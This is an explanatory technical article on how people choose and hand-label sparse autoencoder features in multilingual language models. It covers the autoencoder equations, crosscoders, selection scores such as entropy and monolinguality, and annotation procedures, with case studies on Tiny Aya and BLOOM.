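# Labelling sparse autoencoder features by hand in multilingual language models

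## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and why it needs a label

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few active parts, called features, out of many thousands. Some features respond to things a person can easily name, such as a city, a month or an error in a computer program, and many of these do so whether the text is in English, Korean or Greek. Training does not name the features, so a person or a language model has to read the passages on which a feature is active and write a short description of what they have in common. This description is the feature's label, and in hand labelling a person writes it.

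### Tokens, activations and layers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers based on the tokens that came before. The numbers for a given token after a given layer are the model's activations at that point. They can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, often several thousand in all.

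The use of SAEs rests on two assumptions, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes. The linear representation hypothesis is that concepts correspond to directions in the space of a model's activations. The superposition hypothesis is that a model uses more directions than the space has dimensions, by making them almost perpendicular instead of exactly so. This works because only a few concepts are present at any one token. If both hypotheses hold, the activations at a token are roughly a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and the autoencoder has to recover the list. Templeton and colleagues are fairly convinced of the hypotheses but concede that they have had little testing.

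### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be the activations at one token, a vector of D numbers. The encoder computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here f is a vector of F numbers, one for each feature, and F is normally much larger than D. W_enc is a matrix of learned weights with F rows and D columns, b_enc is a vector of F learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The encoder computes the activation of feature i, written fᵢ, by taking the dot product of x with row i of W_enc, adding the i-th offset, and applying ReLU. A feature "fires" on a token when its activation there is above zero.

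The decoder then tries to rebuild x from f:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector x̂ is the reconstruction, W_dec is a matrix with D rows and F columns, and b_dec is a vector of D offsets. Column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, is the direction of feature i. Since nearly all entries of f are zero, x̂ is the sum of the offsets and a few directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation.

Training adjusts the weights and offsets to make the following loss small, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

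L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which rises with the total activation of all features. λ, which is chosen in advance, sets the penalty's weight. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise reduce it almost to zero by making every activation tiny and every direction long, without changing the reconstruction.

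This penalty is also known to make the surviving activations too small. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, therefore use a "gated" autoencoder, which computes which features are active separately from how active they are. Other common variants include TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations at each token, and JumpReLU, which sets any activation below a learned threshold to zero.

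Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is good enough to work with but may leave about a third of the variation that no label can describe.

### One feature, two sentences

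In this invented example, feature 4,217 has an offset of −2.0, and the model processes "The school reopens in March" and its French translation, "L'école rouvre en mars". For simplicity, each word is one token.

| Token | Dot product with the encoder row | After adding the offset | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | −1.7 | 0 |
| school | 0.9 | −1.1 | 0 |
| reopens | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| in | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
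| March | 8.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| L' | 0.1 | −1.9 | 0 |
| école | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0 |
| rouvre | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| en | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| mars | 7.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The decoder adds 6.1 times the feature's direction to the reconstruction at "March" and 5.4 times at "mars". The autoencoder provides only an arbitrary index for the feature, its direction and its activations. It does not label the feature "month", and the loss does not reward a feature for matching a concept that people have a word for.

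An annotator who looks at the table may well write "month names", although "March", "dates", "spring" and "last word of a short sentence" fit the ten tokens just as well. Only other text can distinguish these labels, for example by showing whether the feature fires on "avril", on "Tuesday", on a protest march or on the planet Mars. The label is the annotator's hypothesis, and most of what it predicts concerns text that the annotator has not read.

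The right label also depends on how many features the autoencoder has. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest, an effect known as feature splitting. Similarly, a small autoencoder could have a single feature for months, while a larger one has a separate feature for March. Some concepts have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the 34-million-feature autoencoder. Concepts that were rare in the training text were the most likely to lack a feature.

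### Why neurons are harder to label

Each neuron in a language model contributes a single number to a layer's activations. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so neurons are hard to label, even though using them would avoid training an autoencoder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, a mix that no short label covers. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) names this property, polysemanticity, as one of the obstacles to understanding what a network does internally.

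Superposition is one cause, since a model with more concepts than neurons has to spread the concepts over them. Bricken and colleagues argue that it is not the only one. They imagine a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only in A, the model predicts perfectly in A and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

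Multilingual text makes the problem worse. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script and then looked for a neuron that responds to the same thing. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script was only a small part of that mixture. They think it makes sense for the model to share a neuron between languages because a passage is rarely in two languages at once, so there is little risk of confusion. Such a neuron can mislead anyone looking for concepts that hold across languages, because it is active in many languages but tracks no concept in any of them.

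Features are less prone than neurons to mixing unrelated things. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues sampled from their smallest autoencoder, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so the autoencoder was not just reproducing individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues suspect that their features still mix some unrelated things at low activations.

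### Shared features, language-specific features and crosscoders

A shared feature is active in several languages, while a language-specific feature is active almost only in one. Both definitions specify where a feature fires but not what it responds to. For example, the Arabic script feature counts as shared because it fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, but it responds to an alphabet. The invented feature 4,217 would also count as shared, with much stronger justification.

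Researchers choose how many languages count as "several". Brinkmann and colleagues study grammatical concepts such as number and tense. For each language, they rank features by their influence on a classifier for the concept, and they call a feature multilingual if it is among the top 32 in at least two languages. The autoencoder's training text also matters. Theirs was trained mostly on English text, so they checked separately that it could reconstruct activations on other languages.

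The cleanest material for comparing languages is parallel sentences, which are translations of the same sentence into several languages, as in the FLORES collections. The school sentence and its French version are a parallel pair. Because the meaning stays fixed, a feature that fires on only one version either responds to something besides the meaning or misses the concept in the other language.

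A different kind of comparison needs a different tool. Two autoencoders trained separately have two separate lists of features, and feature 12 in one has nothing to do with feature 12 in the other. A crosscoder is a variant that learns one common list for several sources, for example several models, or several checkpoints (copies of one model saved at different points in its training). Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, who build on a 2024 proposal by Lindsey and colleagues, write it as

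f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc^c x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

where c stands for a source, x_c for that source's activations at the token and x̂_c for their reconstruction. Each source has its own encoder and decoder weights, but they all use the same f. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors and the sparsity penalties of all sources. A feature thus has one activation and as many directions as there are sources, and the lengths of the directions tell the researcher where it belongs. If the direction is long for one checkpoint and close to zero for another, the feature exists mainly in the first.

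In the crosscoder literature, "shared" normally means shared between checkpoints or models. It refers to languages only when the researchers also compare text in several languages. Bayazit and colleagues do this with BLOOM, a multilingual model, and report that features tied to particular tokens and languages gradually give way to more universal ones during training.

### From *Towards Monosemanticity* to the Golden Gate Bridge

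Systematic labelling of SAE features goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in October 2023 while Huben and colleagues were doing similar work. In the Anthropic paper, Bricken and colleagues used a very small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features on it and concentrated on one with 4,096. They tested the labels of a few features in detail, including those for Arabic script, Hebrew script and DNA sequences, which they say they picked because they were easy to test. To find out whether the typical feature makes sense, one of the team rated a sample of features and neurons without knowing which was which, and the language model Claude wrote explanations for a larger number. The features that the paper connects with human languages mostly respond to a script or a single language, such as German or French.

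*Scaling Monosemanticity* applied the method to a commercial model in May 2024. Templeton and colleagues report that many of the features they found respond to the same concept across languages, and also to images of it, although they trained the autoencoder only on text. Their best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. To test it outside English, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, removed any English in brackets, and ran the model on each. The feature fired strongly on all six sentences, and on each it had the highest average activation of any feature. When they set its activation to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

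### What the label "month names" claims

Someone who labels a feature "month names" claims that it fires on the names of months, that it fires on little else, and that it does so in every language.

The claim that the feature fires on months is about sensitivity. It is false if the feature doesn't fire on "August", and the miss rate is the share of mentions of months on which the feature doesn't fire. Bricken and colleagues could measure sensitivity for Arabic script because a program can recognise the script from its character codes. In a random sample, their feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second feature fired in just those places. Sensitivity is much harder to measure for concepts that no program can recognise. Templeton and colleagues say they had trouble measuring it rigorously, because this requires an unbiased supply of text about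 the concept and because a feature may represent something narrower than its label.

How specific the Arabic script feature is, meaning how rarely it fires on other text, depends on how strong an activation has to be before it counts. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% among its faintest activations and 98% among those above 5. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on other bridges. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes published online, objects that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives false security, because most of the time the bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had already argued that the largest activations influence the model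 most and that the very weak ones probably mean little. That is a fair defence of the label as a description of strong activations, but the label still does not describe every token on which the feature fires.

The claim about every language means that the other two claims must hold in each language. The feature has to fire on "mars" in French and "März" in German, and it must not fire on anything in those languages that only resembles a month. An annotator who has read only English examples has no evidence on either point. The six Wikipedia sentences, one per language, are evidence that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires on the bridge in six more languages. Since all six are about the bridge, they cannot show what else the feature fires on in Korean or Greek.

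## Choosing which features to label

The sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, have 131,072 features in each of 16 layers, or about 2.1 million in all. People can read the examples for only a tiny fraction of them. Researchers therefore compute a score for every feature and read examples only for the ones that score well. If a feature for month names scores badly, no annotator sees it, so the score also limits which concepts can appear among the labels.

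Several of the scores used to choose features come from studies of language-specific features. Someone looking for features shared across languages has to reverse their rankings, which works less well than one might expect.

### Activation rates and their entropy

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, start from how often a feature fires in each language. For a given feature, let p_k be the share of tokens in the text of language k on which its activation is above zero. Dividing each rate by the sum over all l languages gives shares that add up to 1, and the entropy H measures how evenly they are spread:

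q_k = p_k / (p_1 + … + p_l)

H = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k

H is zero for a feature that fires in only one language, and it reaches its maximum, ln l, for a feature that fires equally often in all of them. The method, SAE-LAPE, adapts an earlier measure for neurons called language activation probability entropy. Here are two invented features in four languages, where the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39:

| Feature | English | French | Korean | Greek | Entropy |
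|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.38 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

Entropy doesn't depend on how often a feature fires overall. If all of feature A's rates were a thousand times smaller, its entropy would still be 1.38. Andrylie and colleagues therefore add cut-offs, which, as they describe the procedure, determine which features they select. They keep a feature only if, in at least one language, it fires on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples. They then assign the feature to each language where its firing rate is at least half its highest rate. Feature B, if it also passes the 98% test, is assigned to English alone. Feature A is dropped because its highest rate is only 0.09, even though it fires almost equally often in every language.

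In Llama 3.2 1B, with text in 15 languages, this left 540 language-specific features and 503 shared ones. The language-specific features and those shared by two to eight languages are mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages are concentrated in the early and middle layers, so those layers are the best place to start looking for widely shared concepts in this model.

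The 10% filter makes sense for finding features that track a language as a whole, but it removes almost every feature with a label like "month". Andrylie and colleagues report that the 95th percentile of activation rates in their autoencoders is 0.0007, or seven tokens in 10,000. A feature that fires only on the names of months would fire on far less than 10% of the tokens in ordinary text, so the 503 shared features are not a representative sample of the concepts that languages share. The filter also casts doubt on some of the study's narrower machine-written labels, such as "Thailand" for a Thai feature and "Brazil" for a Portuguese one. Both features passed the filter, so each must fire on more than a tenth of the tokens in its language, and a country's name can only describe the strongest of those activations.

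Lowering the filter would let in the month feature, but also many others. Commas, full stops and digits occur at broadly similar rates in many languages, so their features have high entropy too. The entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens a feature fires on, so a feature that responds to months in English, surnames in Korean and verb endings in Turkish could score as well as a real month feature. A real month feature could score badly if the English text were news and the Korean text were fiction, which is a good reason to compute the rates on parallel sentences.

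### Shared and language-specific features in Tiny Aya

Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, a community research post by Farseen Shaikh and two teammates, gives the fullest count of this kind. Tiny Aya is a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages, with a general variant (Global) and three regional ones. The team trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on layer 28 of each variant and ran each autoencoder on about 1,000 parallel sentences from FLORES-200 in each of 61 languages.

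They call a feature language-specific if at least 60% of its firing is in one language, and script-specific if at least 50% is in one writing system. A feature is universal if its entropy across scripts is at least 0.70, and the rest are mixed.

| Variant | Language-specific | Script-specific | Universal | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 226 | 975 | 12,504 | 2,640 |
| Fire (South Asia) | 233 | 717 | 12,909 | 2,504 |
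| Earth (Africa and West Asia) | 197 | 844 | 12,631 | 2,680 |
| Water (South-East and East Asia) | 203 | 832 | 12,518 | 2,791 |

About 76% of the features in the Global variant are universal, compared with 503 of the two million features in Llama 3.2 1B. The models and layers differ, but the 10% filter probably explains most of the gap.

The team had to correct the language-specific column before using it. An average Irish token activates about 645 features, compared with 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati, and in the first count Irish had 752 of the 941 language-specific features. The team then scaled the firing counts so that every language had the same total. For example, if a feature fires 60 times in Irish and 20 times in English, Irish has 75% of its firing. Dividing those counts by 645 and 143 lowers the Irish share to 40%, so the feature no longer passes the 60% test. Even after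 the correction, 93 of the 226 features in the Global variant are Irish, and 40 of the 61 languages have at most one such feature.

The universal column is less reliable than its size suggests. The autoencoders had around 140 active features per token in use, compared with 64 in training, and the team warns that some weak features that fire broadly end up in this group. One universal feature fires on ordinal numbers in six scripts, which is the kind of shared concept a labeller hopes to find, but the team does not report how many of the others respond to punctuation. The FLORES sentences also contain the same names and Latin-letter technical terms in every language, which the team notes could make a feature for Latin letters look universal. The team used one layer and one training run per variant, and did not test other thresholds.

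It would help to know how many features appear specific to one language or period when there is no systematic difference to find. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, checks this in its crosscoders, which compare languages or periods. It uses a null crosscoder, whose conditions do not differ systematically, and accepts the real crosscoder only if it has at least twice as many specific features as the null one. *ChronoLens* also warns that the sparsity penalty can shrink a feature's direction more in one condition than in another, making a shared feature look specific.

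### The monolinguality score

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, use the strength of a feature's activations as well as their frequency. For a feature and a language L, their monolinguality score is

ν_L = μ_L − γ_L

where μ_L is the feature's mean activation over all tokens in L and γ_L is the average of its mean activations in the other languages. For each language they rank all features by ν and take the top few.

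Deng and colleagues give the example of feature 13788 in layer 10 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Its mean activation is 16.51 in Chinese, 4.69 in Japanese, 2.49 in Korean, 1.98 in Thai, 0.52 in Vietnamese and 0.18 in Arabic, and zero to two decimal places in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. For Chinese, γ is 9.86 / 9, or about 1.10, so ν is about 15.4. For Japanese, ν is about 2.3. They suggest that the feature is related to Chinese. Chinese characters might explain the Japanese activations but are unlikely to explain the Thai ones, so an annotator would have to read the Thai tokens to find out why the feature activates on them.

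Because ν is a difference, it favours features with large activations. A feature with a mean activation of 100 in Chinese and 80 in every other language would score 20 and outrank feature 13788, although it is hardly specific to Chinese. A feature can also rank highly for two closely related languages. Deng and colleagues found that in six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish.

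The score ν is of little use for finding shared features, because it is about zero both for a month feature that is equally active in every language and for a feature that almost never fires. Entropy at least distinguishes an even spread of activity across languages from an uneven one.

*LangFIR* (2026) adds a filter that might be more useful here. It removes features that also fire on random tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this removed nearly all the features that were consistently active in a language, typically leaving fewer than five language-specific features per language. The same filter could shorten a list of features shared across languages, because a feature that is just as active on random tokens is a poor candidate for a concept label.

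None of these scores can separate a language from its script. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites a finding that rewriting text from a non-Latin script in Latin letters largely changes which features it activates. A feature selected as "Hindi" may therefore be a feature for the Devanagari script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which reuses SAE-LAPE, makes this claim more generally in its title.

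### Keeping what both translations activate

An obvious way to look for shared concepts is to keep the features that fire on both sentences of a parallel pair. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, also average the two activations. If feature i has activation aᵢ on the English text and bᵢ on the translation, its averaged activation is

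cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ) / 2 if both are above zero, and cᵢ = 0 otherwise.

One study used descriptions of classes, such as "Author", from 16 ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that list the kinds of thing in a field and how they relate. The study machine-translated each description into French and Chinese and ran all the versions through Gemma 2 2B. In the study's example, the English description of "Author" activates 11 features and the Chinese one activates eight. The two share only features 2446, 5327 and 6035. Feature 2446 has an activation of 57.1 in English and 21.1 in Chinese, an average of 39.1.

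To test the averages, they measured how similar the classes are and correlated this with 174 pairs of classes known to match. With short descriptions, the correlation was 0.09 for English alone, 0.39 for the English-French average and 0.33 for the English-Chinese average. With longer descriptions, the figures were 0.18, 0.20 and 0.35. The averages seem to preserve some information about meaning that the English activations obscure, although the gain from French almost disappears with longer descriptions.

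It may not be possible to label the three surviving "Author" features. Their machine-written labels mention the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". None of these has anything to do with authors, and O'Reilly and colleagues concede that the labels don't match what a person would expect. The labels may be wrong. The features may also be responding to the format of the descriptions, which all follow a similar template whose traces can survive translation. A useful control would be to drop the same number of features at random and see whether the correlation still rises, but O'Reilly and colleagues do not report one.

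When the rule compares whole sentences, it can also pass a feature that fires on unrelated words. A feature that fires on "school" in "The school reopens in March" and on "mars" in the French version passes because it is active on both sentences. The labeller therefore has to check that the feature fires on words that translate each other. A feature for the final full stop passes even this check on every pair in the collection. To remove it, the labeller needs sentences that lack the concept being labelled, because the full-stop feature will fire on those too.

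### Starting from a known concept

A researcher who already has a concept in mind can search for matching features using sentences with and without it. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, did this for neurons in BLOOM and in a smaller model of their own. They took 200 word senses from WordNet, a dictionary database that gives each meaning of a word its own entry. For each sense, they collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences with it and 1,000 without it, then machine-translated them all.

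They score each neuron by its average precision. This means ranking the sentences by the neuron's highest activation in each, and then computing

AP = (1/N⁺) Σ_r (number of positives in the top r) / r

where N⁺ is the number of sentences with the concept and the sum runs only over the ranks r at which such a sentence stands. Suppose there are five sentences and the three about months rank first, second and fourth. Then AP is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3, or about 0.92. A neuron that ranks the sentences at random scores roughly the share of positives, which in this data is anywhere from 0.09 to 0.5 depending on the concept. A score of 0.6 is thus impressive for a rare sense and unremarkable for a common one.

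The calculation needs only one activation per sentence, so it would work just as well for SAE features. It doesn't matter if a month feature fires on only one token in a thousand, because the researcher supplies sentences that mention months. Computing the score separately in each language shows whether the same unit detects the concept in all of them. Riemenschneider and Frank found that the neurons' scores in different languages became more similar during BLOOM's training.

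*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) applies the same idea to SAE features, with slang as the concept. It scores a feature by its activation rate on slang minus its rate on literal language, and keeps it if it is among the top 100 in all three source languages. Three of the top ten English features in layer 20 show what the subtraction hides:

| Feature | Rate on slang | Rate on literal language | Difference (points) |
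|---|---|---|---|
| 35440 | 59.9% | 7.8% | 52.1 |
| 88782 | 17.3% | 0.3% | 17.0 |
| 40141 | 42.0% | 25.0% | 17.0 |

Features 88782 and 40141 have the same score but would need different labels. Feature 88782 almost never fires on literal language but misses most of the slang, so it may represent one kind of slang. Feature 40141 often fires on both, so "slang" would describe it poorly. An annotator should see how often a feature fires on slang and how often it fires on literal language, not only the difference between the two rates.

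A search that starts from a concept only finds concepts that somebody thought of. Its results also depend on the negative sentences. If the sentences without months never mention time, a feature for dates or schedules will score about as well as one for months.

### Ranking by effect on a task

All the scores so far measure when a feature fires, which leaves open whether the model makes any use of it. The alternative is to rank features by their effect on a task. In the simplest version, the effect of feature i is

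Eᵢ = average of m(x) − m(x with fᵢ set to zero)

where x is an example and m is a measure of success, such as the probability of the right answer. The ranking that Brinkmann and colleagues use for grammatical concepts is of this kind. When they ablated only the multilingual features, meaning that they set their activations to zero, their grammatical classifiers fell to near chance across languages. Bayazit and colleagues also rank by causal effect in their BLOOM study.

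Everything in the task's sentences can affect the result. If the task is to name the month after March, turning off a month feature will hurt performance, but so may turning off a feature for the word "after" or one for questions. If a grammar test uses the same twenty nouns throughout, features for those nouns can rank higher. Varying the vocabulary helps, and so does using the same task in several languages, although translated test items still share their subject matter.

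A ranking that tests one feature at a time will underrate features that compensate for each other. Deng and colleagues found that in some layers, turning off the top two French features together harmed the model's French more than the combined effect of turning off each one separately.

Ranking each language separately can also hide shared features. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) ranks features by their use to a text classifier, not by ablation. The overlap between its 20 best features for English and its 20 best for Spanish or Chinese is often only 0.06 to 0.26. Yet classifiers trained on English can do well in other languages, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.888 in Russian. The overlap may be low because many features work in both languages but make only one of the lists, for example by ranking 15th in one language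 and 40th in the other.

### The languages the autoencoder was trained on

Scores can only identify features that the autoencoder has learned, and it may not learn features for languages missing from its training data. Andrylie and colleagues studied 15 languages, but the autoencoders they used for Llama 3.2 1B were trained mostly on English, German, French, Spanish and Italian text, and those for Gemma 2 mainly on English. Deng and colleagues list the lack of curated multilingual training data among their limitations. The Tiny Aya autoencoders were trained on a balanced mix of 61 languages, but it did not include Hausa, Igbo, Shona, Wolof, Xhosa or Zulu.

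*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests how much an autoencoder's training languages matter. The researchers trained two sets of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on Wikipedia text, one set on English and the other on an even mix of 21 languages, with the same settings and amount of text. They then used the features to steer the models, raising activations to push the output towards a particular language. The steering direction consists of each feature's mean activation in the target language minus its mean in the others, so it is close to a list of every feature's monolinguality score.

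The table gives translation results at the layers the study recommends. Each cell shows the figure for the multilingual autoencoder first, then the figure for the English-only one.

| Model and layer | Output in the intended language (%) | Translation quality (COMET) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 14 | 54.38 / 52.19 | 73.55 / 73.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 23 | 24.33 / 21.73 | 58.23 / 55.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 13 | 58.24 / 62.14 | 66.27 / 60.44 |
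| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 56.97 / 60.92 | 73.25 / 71.57 |

These figures show a mixed advantage for multilingual training. In Gemma, the multilingual autoencoders are slightly ahead on both measures, while in Llama they give better translations but produce the intended language less often. *Multilingual Steering by Design* nevertheless describes the advantage as consistent.

For labelling, it matters more whether English-only training leaves concepts without a feature. The researchers argue that it does, and that features for rarer, language-specific patterns come out weak or vanish. But they measured steering and how well the activations separate languages. They did not count shared features or check whether a concept had a feature in one autoencoder and not in the other. Each training run also used only about 123 million tokens, or roughly 6 million per language in the multilingual mix.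 Rare concepts are the most likely to lack a feature, so a mix of this size may cover more languages but fewer concepts.

Tibetan is one of the 21 languages. If the month feature in an English-only autoencoder does not activate on Tibetan months, the model may represent those months differently, or the autoencoder may not have learned the part of the representation used for Tibetan. An annotator can easily gauge how likely the second explanation is by checking how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations on Tibetan text, as Brinkmann and colleagues did for the languages they studied.

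## Reading the examples and writing the label

Once a score has cut the list to a few dozen features, someone has to read the text on which they fire. There is no standard procedure for this, and papers often describe theirs in a paragraph or two. Bayazit and colleagues give a fairly complete account in their study of BLOOM, including all the labels and the questions the annotators answered.

### From examples to a description

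The steps below use the invented feature 4,217, which fires on the names of months.

1. Collect the top-activating examples separately for each language, for instance 20 passages in each, and write the activation next to every passage. The 20 strongest Greek passages may all be weaker than the weakest English one on the list, which a list of passages alone would hide.
2. Mark the tokens on which the feature fires, usually with darker shading for higher activations. The explanation has to lie in the shaded token and the text before it, because these models read from left to right.
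3. Sample weaker activations. One way is to divide the range from zero to the maximum into five bands and draw a few passages from each. If the feature fires at 6 on months and at 1 on weekdays and seasons, "month names" describes only the upper bands.
4. Look at which next tokens the feature promotes. To do this, ablate the feature and compute Δ(t) = log p(t with the feature) − log p(t without it) for every token t in the vocabulary. A month feature might have a high Δ for year numbers. If Δ is highest for "protesters", the label is probably wrong.
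5. Write a description that is specific enough to be wrong. It should name the tokens, any context they need and the languages in which the annotator has seen them.
6. Look for counterexamples of both kinds, namely months on which the feature is silent and activations on anything else. The annotator can also write some, using the other meanings of "March" and "mars".
7. If no description survives, record "no interpretation".

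Step 2 is easy to forget. Bayazit and colleagues also labelled features of Pythia and OLMo, two models trained mainly on English, and in each model they describe a feature as detecting first names that no last name follows. But the model computes the activation on "Maria" before it has read the next word. The feature may respond to earlier text that makes a last name unlikely, in which case the label should describe that text.

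### The questions annotators answer

Bayazit and colleagues adapted their questions from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), in which people rated features and neurons of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For each feature, annotators saw the tokens on which it fired most strongly, then the next tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers ablated it, then passages with its activations shaded in blue. They answered the questions on the same page.

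| | Marks and colleagues | Bayazit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | Volunteers from an online group of machine learning researchers | The authors |
| Description | Free text | Free text |
| Interpretability | 0 to 100 | 0 to 1: how well do the examples fit the description? |
| Complexity | 0 to 100 | 0 to 1: how broad or varied is what the feature responds to? |
| Languages | Not asked | Asked for BLOOM: where does it fire most? |
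| Published ratings | Mean interpretability for each group | None |

In the earlier study, randomly chosen features had a mean interpretability of 52.8, compared with 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons. The 30 features with the largest effect on a grammar task scored 62.3, and the 30 with the largest effect on a task about people's professions scored 81.5. So ranking features by their effect on a task, as Bayazit and colleagues do, may also help select features that are easier to label.

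The interpretability question is a weak check on any single label because the annotator writes a description to fit some passages and then rates how well the same passages fit it. A label that describes only what a feature does in English can score 1.0 if all the passages are in English. The rating would be more useful if a second person gave it, or if the annotator rated passages they hadn't seen while writing the description.

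### BLOOM at three points in its training

Bayazit and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of BLOOM-1B, using checkpoints saved after 6 billion, 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens. The model had become much better at making verbs agree with their subjects by 6 billion tokens and hardly improved after 55 billion, although its activations kept changing.

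To choose features, they used 4,760 English and French examples from CLAMS, a test set that Mueller, Nicolai and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Evaluation of Word Prediction Models*, built from sentence templates. In a typical item, the model has to prefer "swims" to "swim" after "The farmer that the parents love". The measure of error is

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

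and a feature's effect is the amount by which ablating it raises m. The researchers estimated this from gradients, which is much faster than ablating thousands of features one at a time. They then computed each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effect| over the three checkpoints)

For example, effects of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.14 give shares of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28. The shares don't show how large the effects are, so effects of 1.8, 1.8 and 1.4 would give the same shares. They also don't show the sign, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does harm at another can look equally useful at both.

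The researchers took the ten features with the largest effect at each checkpoint. This gave 20 different features, since some were in the top ten at more than one checkpoint. They read the passages from pretraining text that activated each feature most. For languages that none of them spoke natively, they used translators and had at least one native speaker verify the result. They did not see the shares while annotating. This was a sensible precaution because they argue that features become more abstract and less tied to one language during training, and an annotator who knew that a feature mattered only at the last checkpoint might give it a more abstract label. They report no figure for agreement between annotators. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) published with the paper, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut answer "no" to the question about human annotators because they did the work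 themselves.

They labelled 14 of the 20 features. The labels below are shortened.

| Feature | Label | Languages | Share at 6B / 55B / 341B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3672 | Ellipses, question marks and exclamation marks | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 1.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 10388 | Plural nouns | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.83 / 0.14 / 0.03 |
| 7122 | Main verbs | English | 0.78 / 0.14 / 0.07 |
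| 9163 | Key word of a longer noun phrase | English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.72 / 0.23 / 0.06 |
| 15288 | The letters "ev" | French, Portuguese, Spanish; in one list also English | 0.62 / 0.17 / 0.20 |
| 15758 | Key word of a compound noun | English | 0.56 / 0.27 / 0.17 |
| 12525 | Boss | English, French, Hindi, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.36 / 0.36 / 0.28 |
| 15248 | The word "that" | English | 0.35 / 0.41 / 0.24 |
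| 10862 | Predicts words related to "consult" | English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.15 / 0.63 / 0.22 |
| 12140 | Relative pronouns | Arabic, English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.35 / 0.32 / 0.32 |
| 5819 | Start of a clause after punctuation | Arabic, English, French, Spanish | 0.39 / 0.26 / 0.35 |
| 4610 | Verb or adjective that takes a particle or preposition | English, French, Portuguese, Spanish | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.37 |
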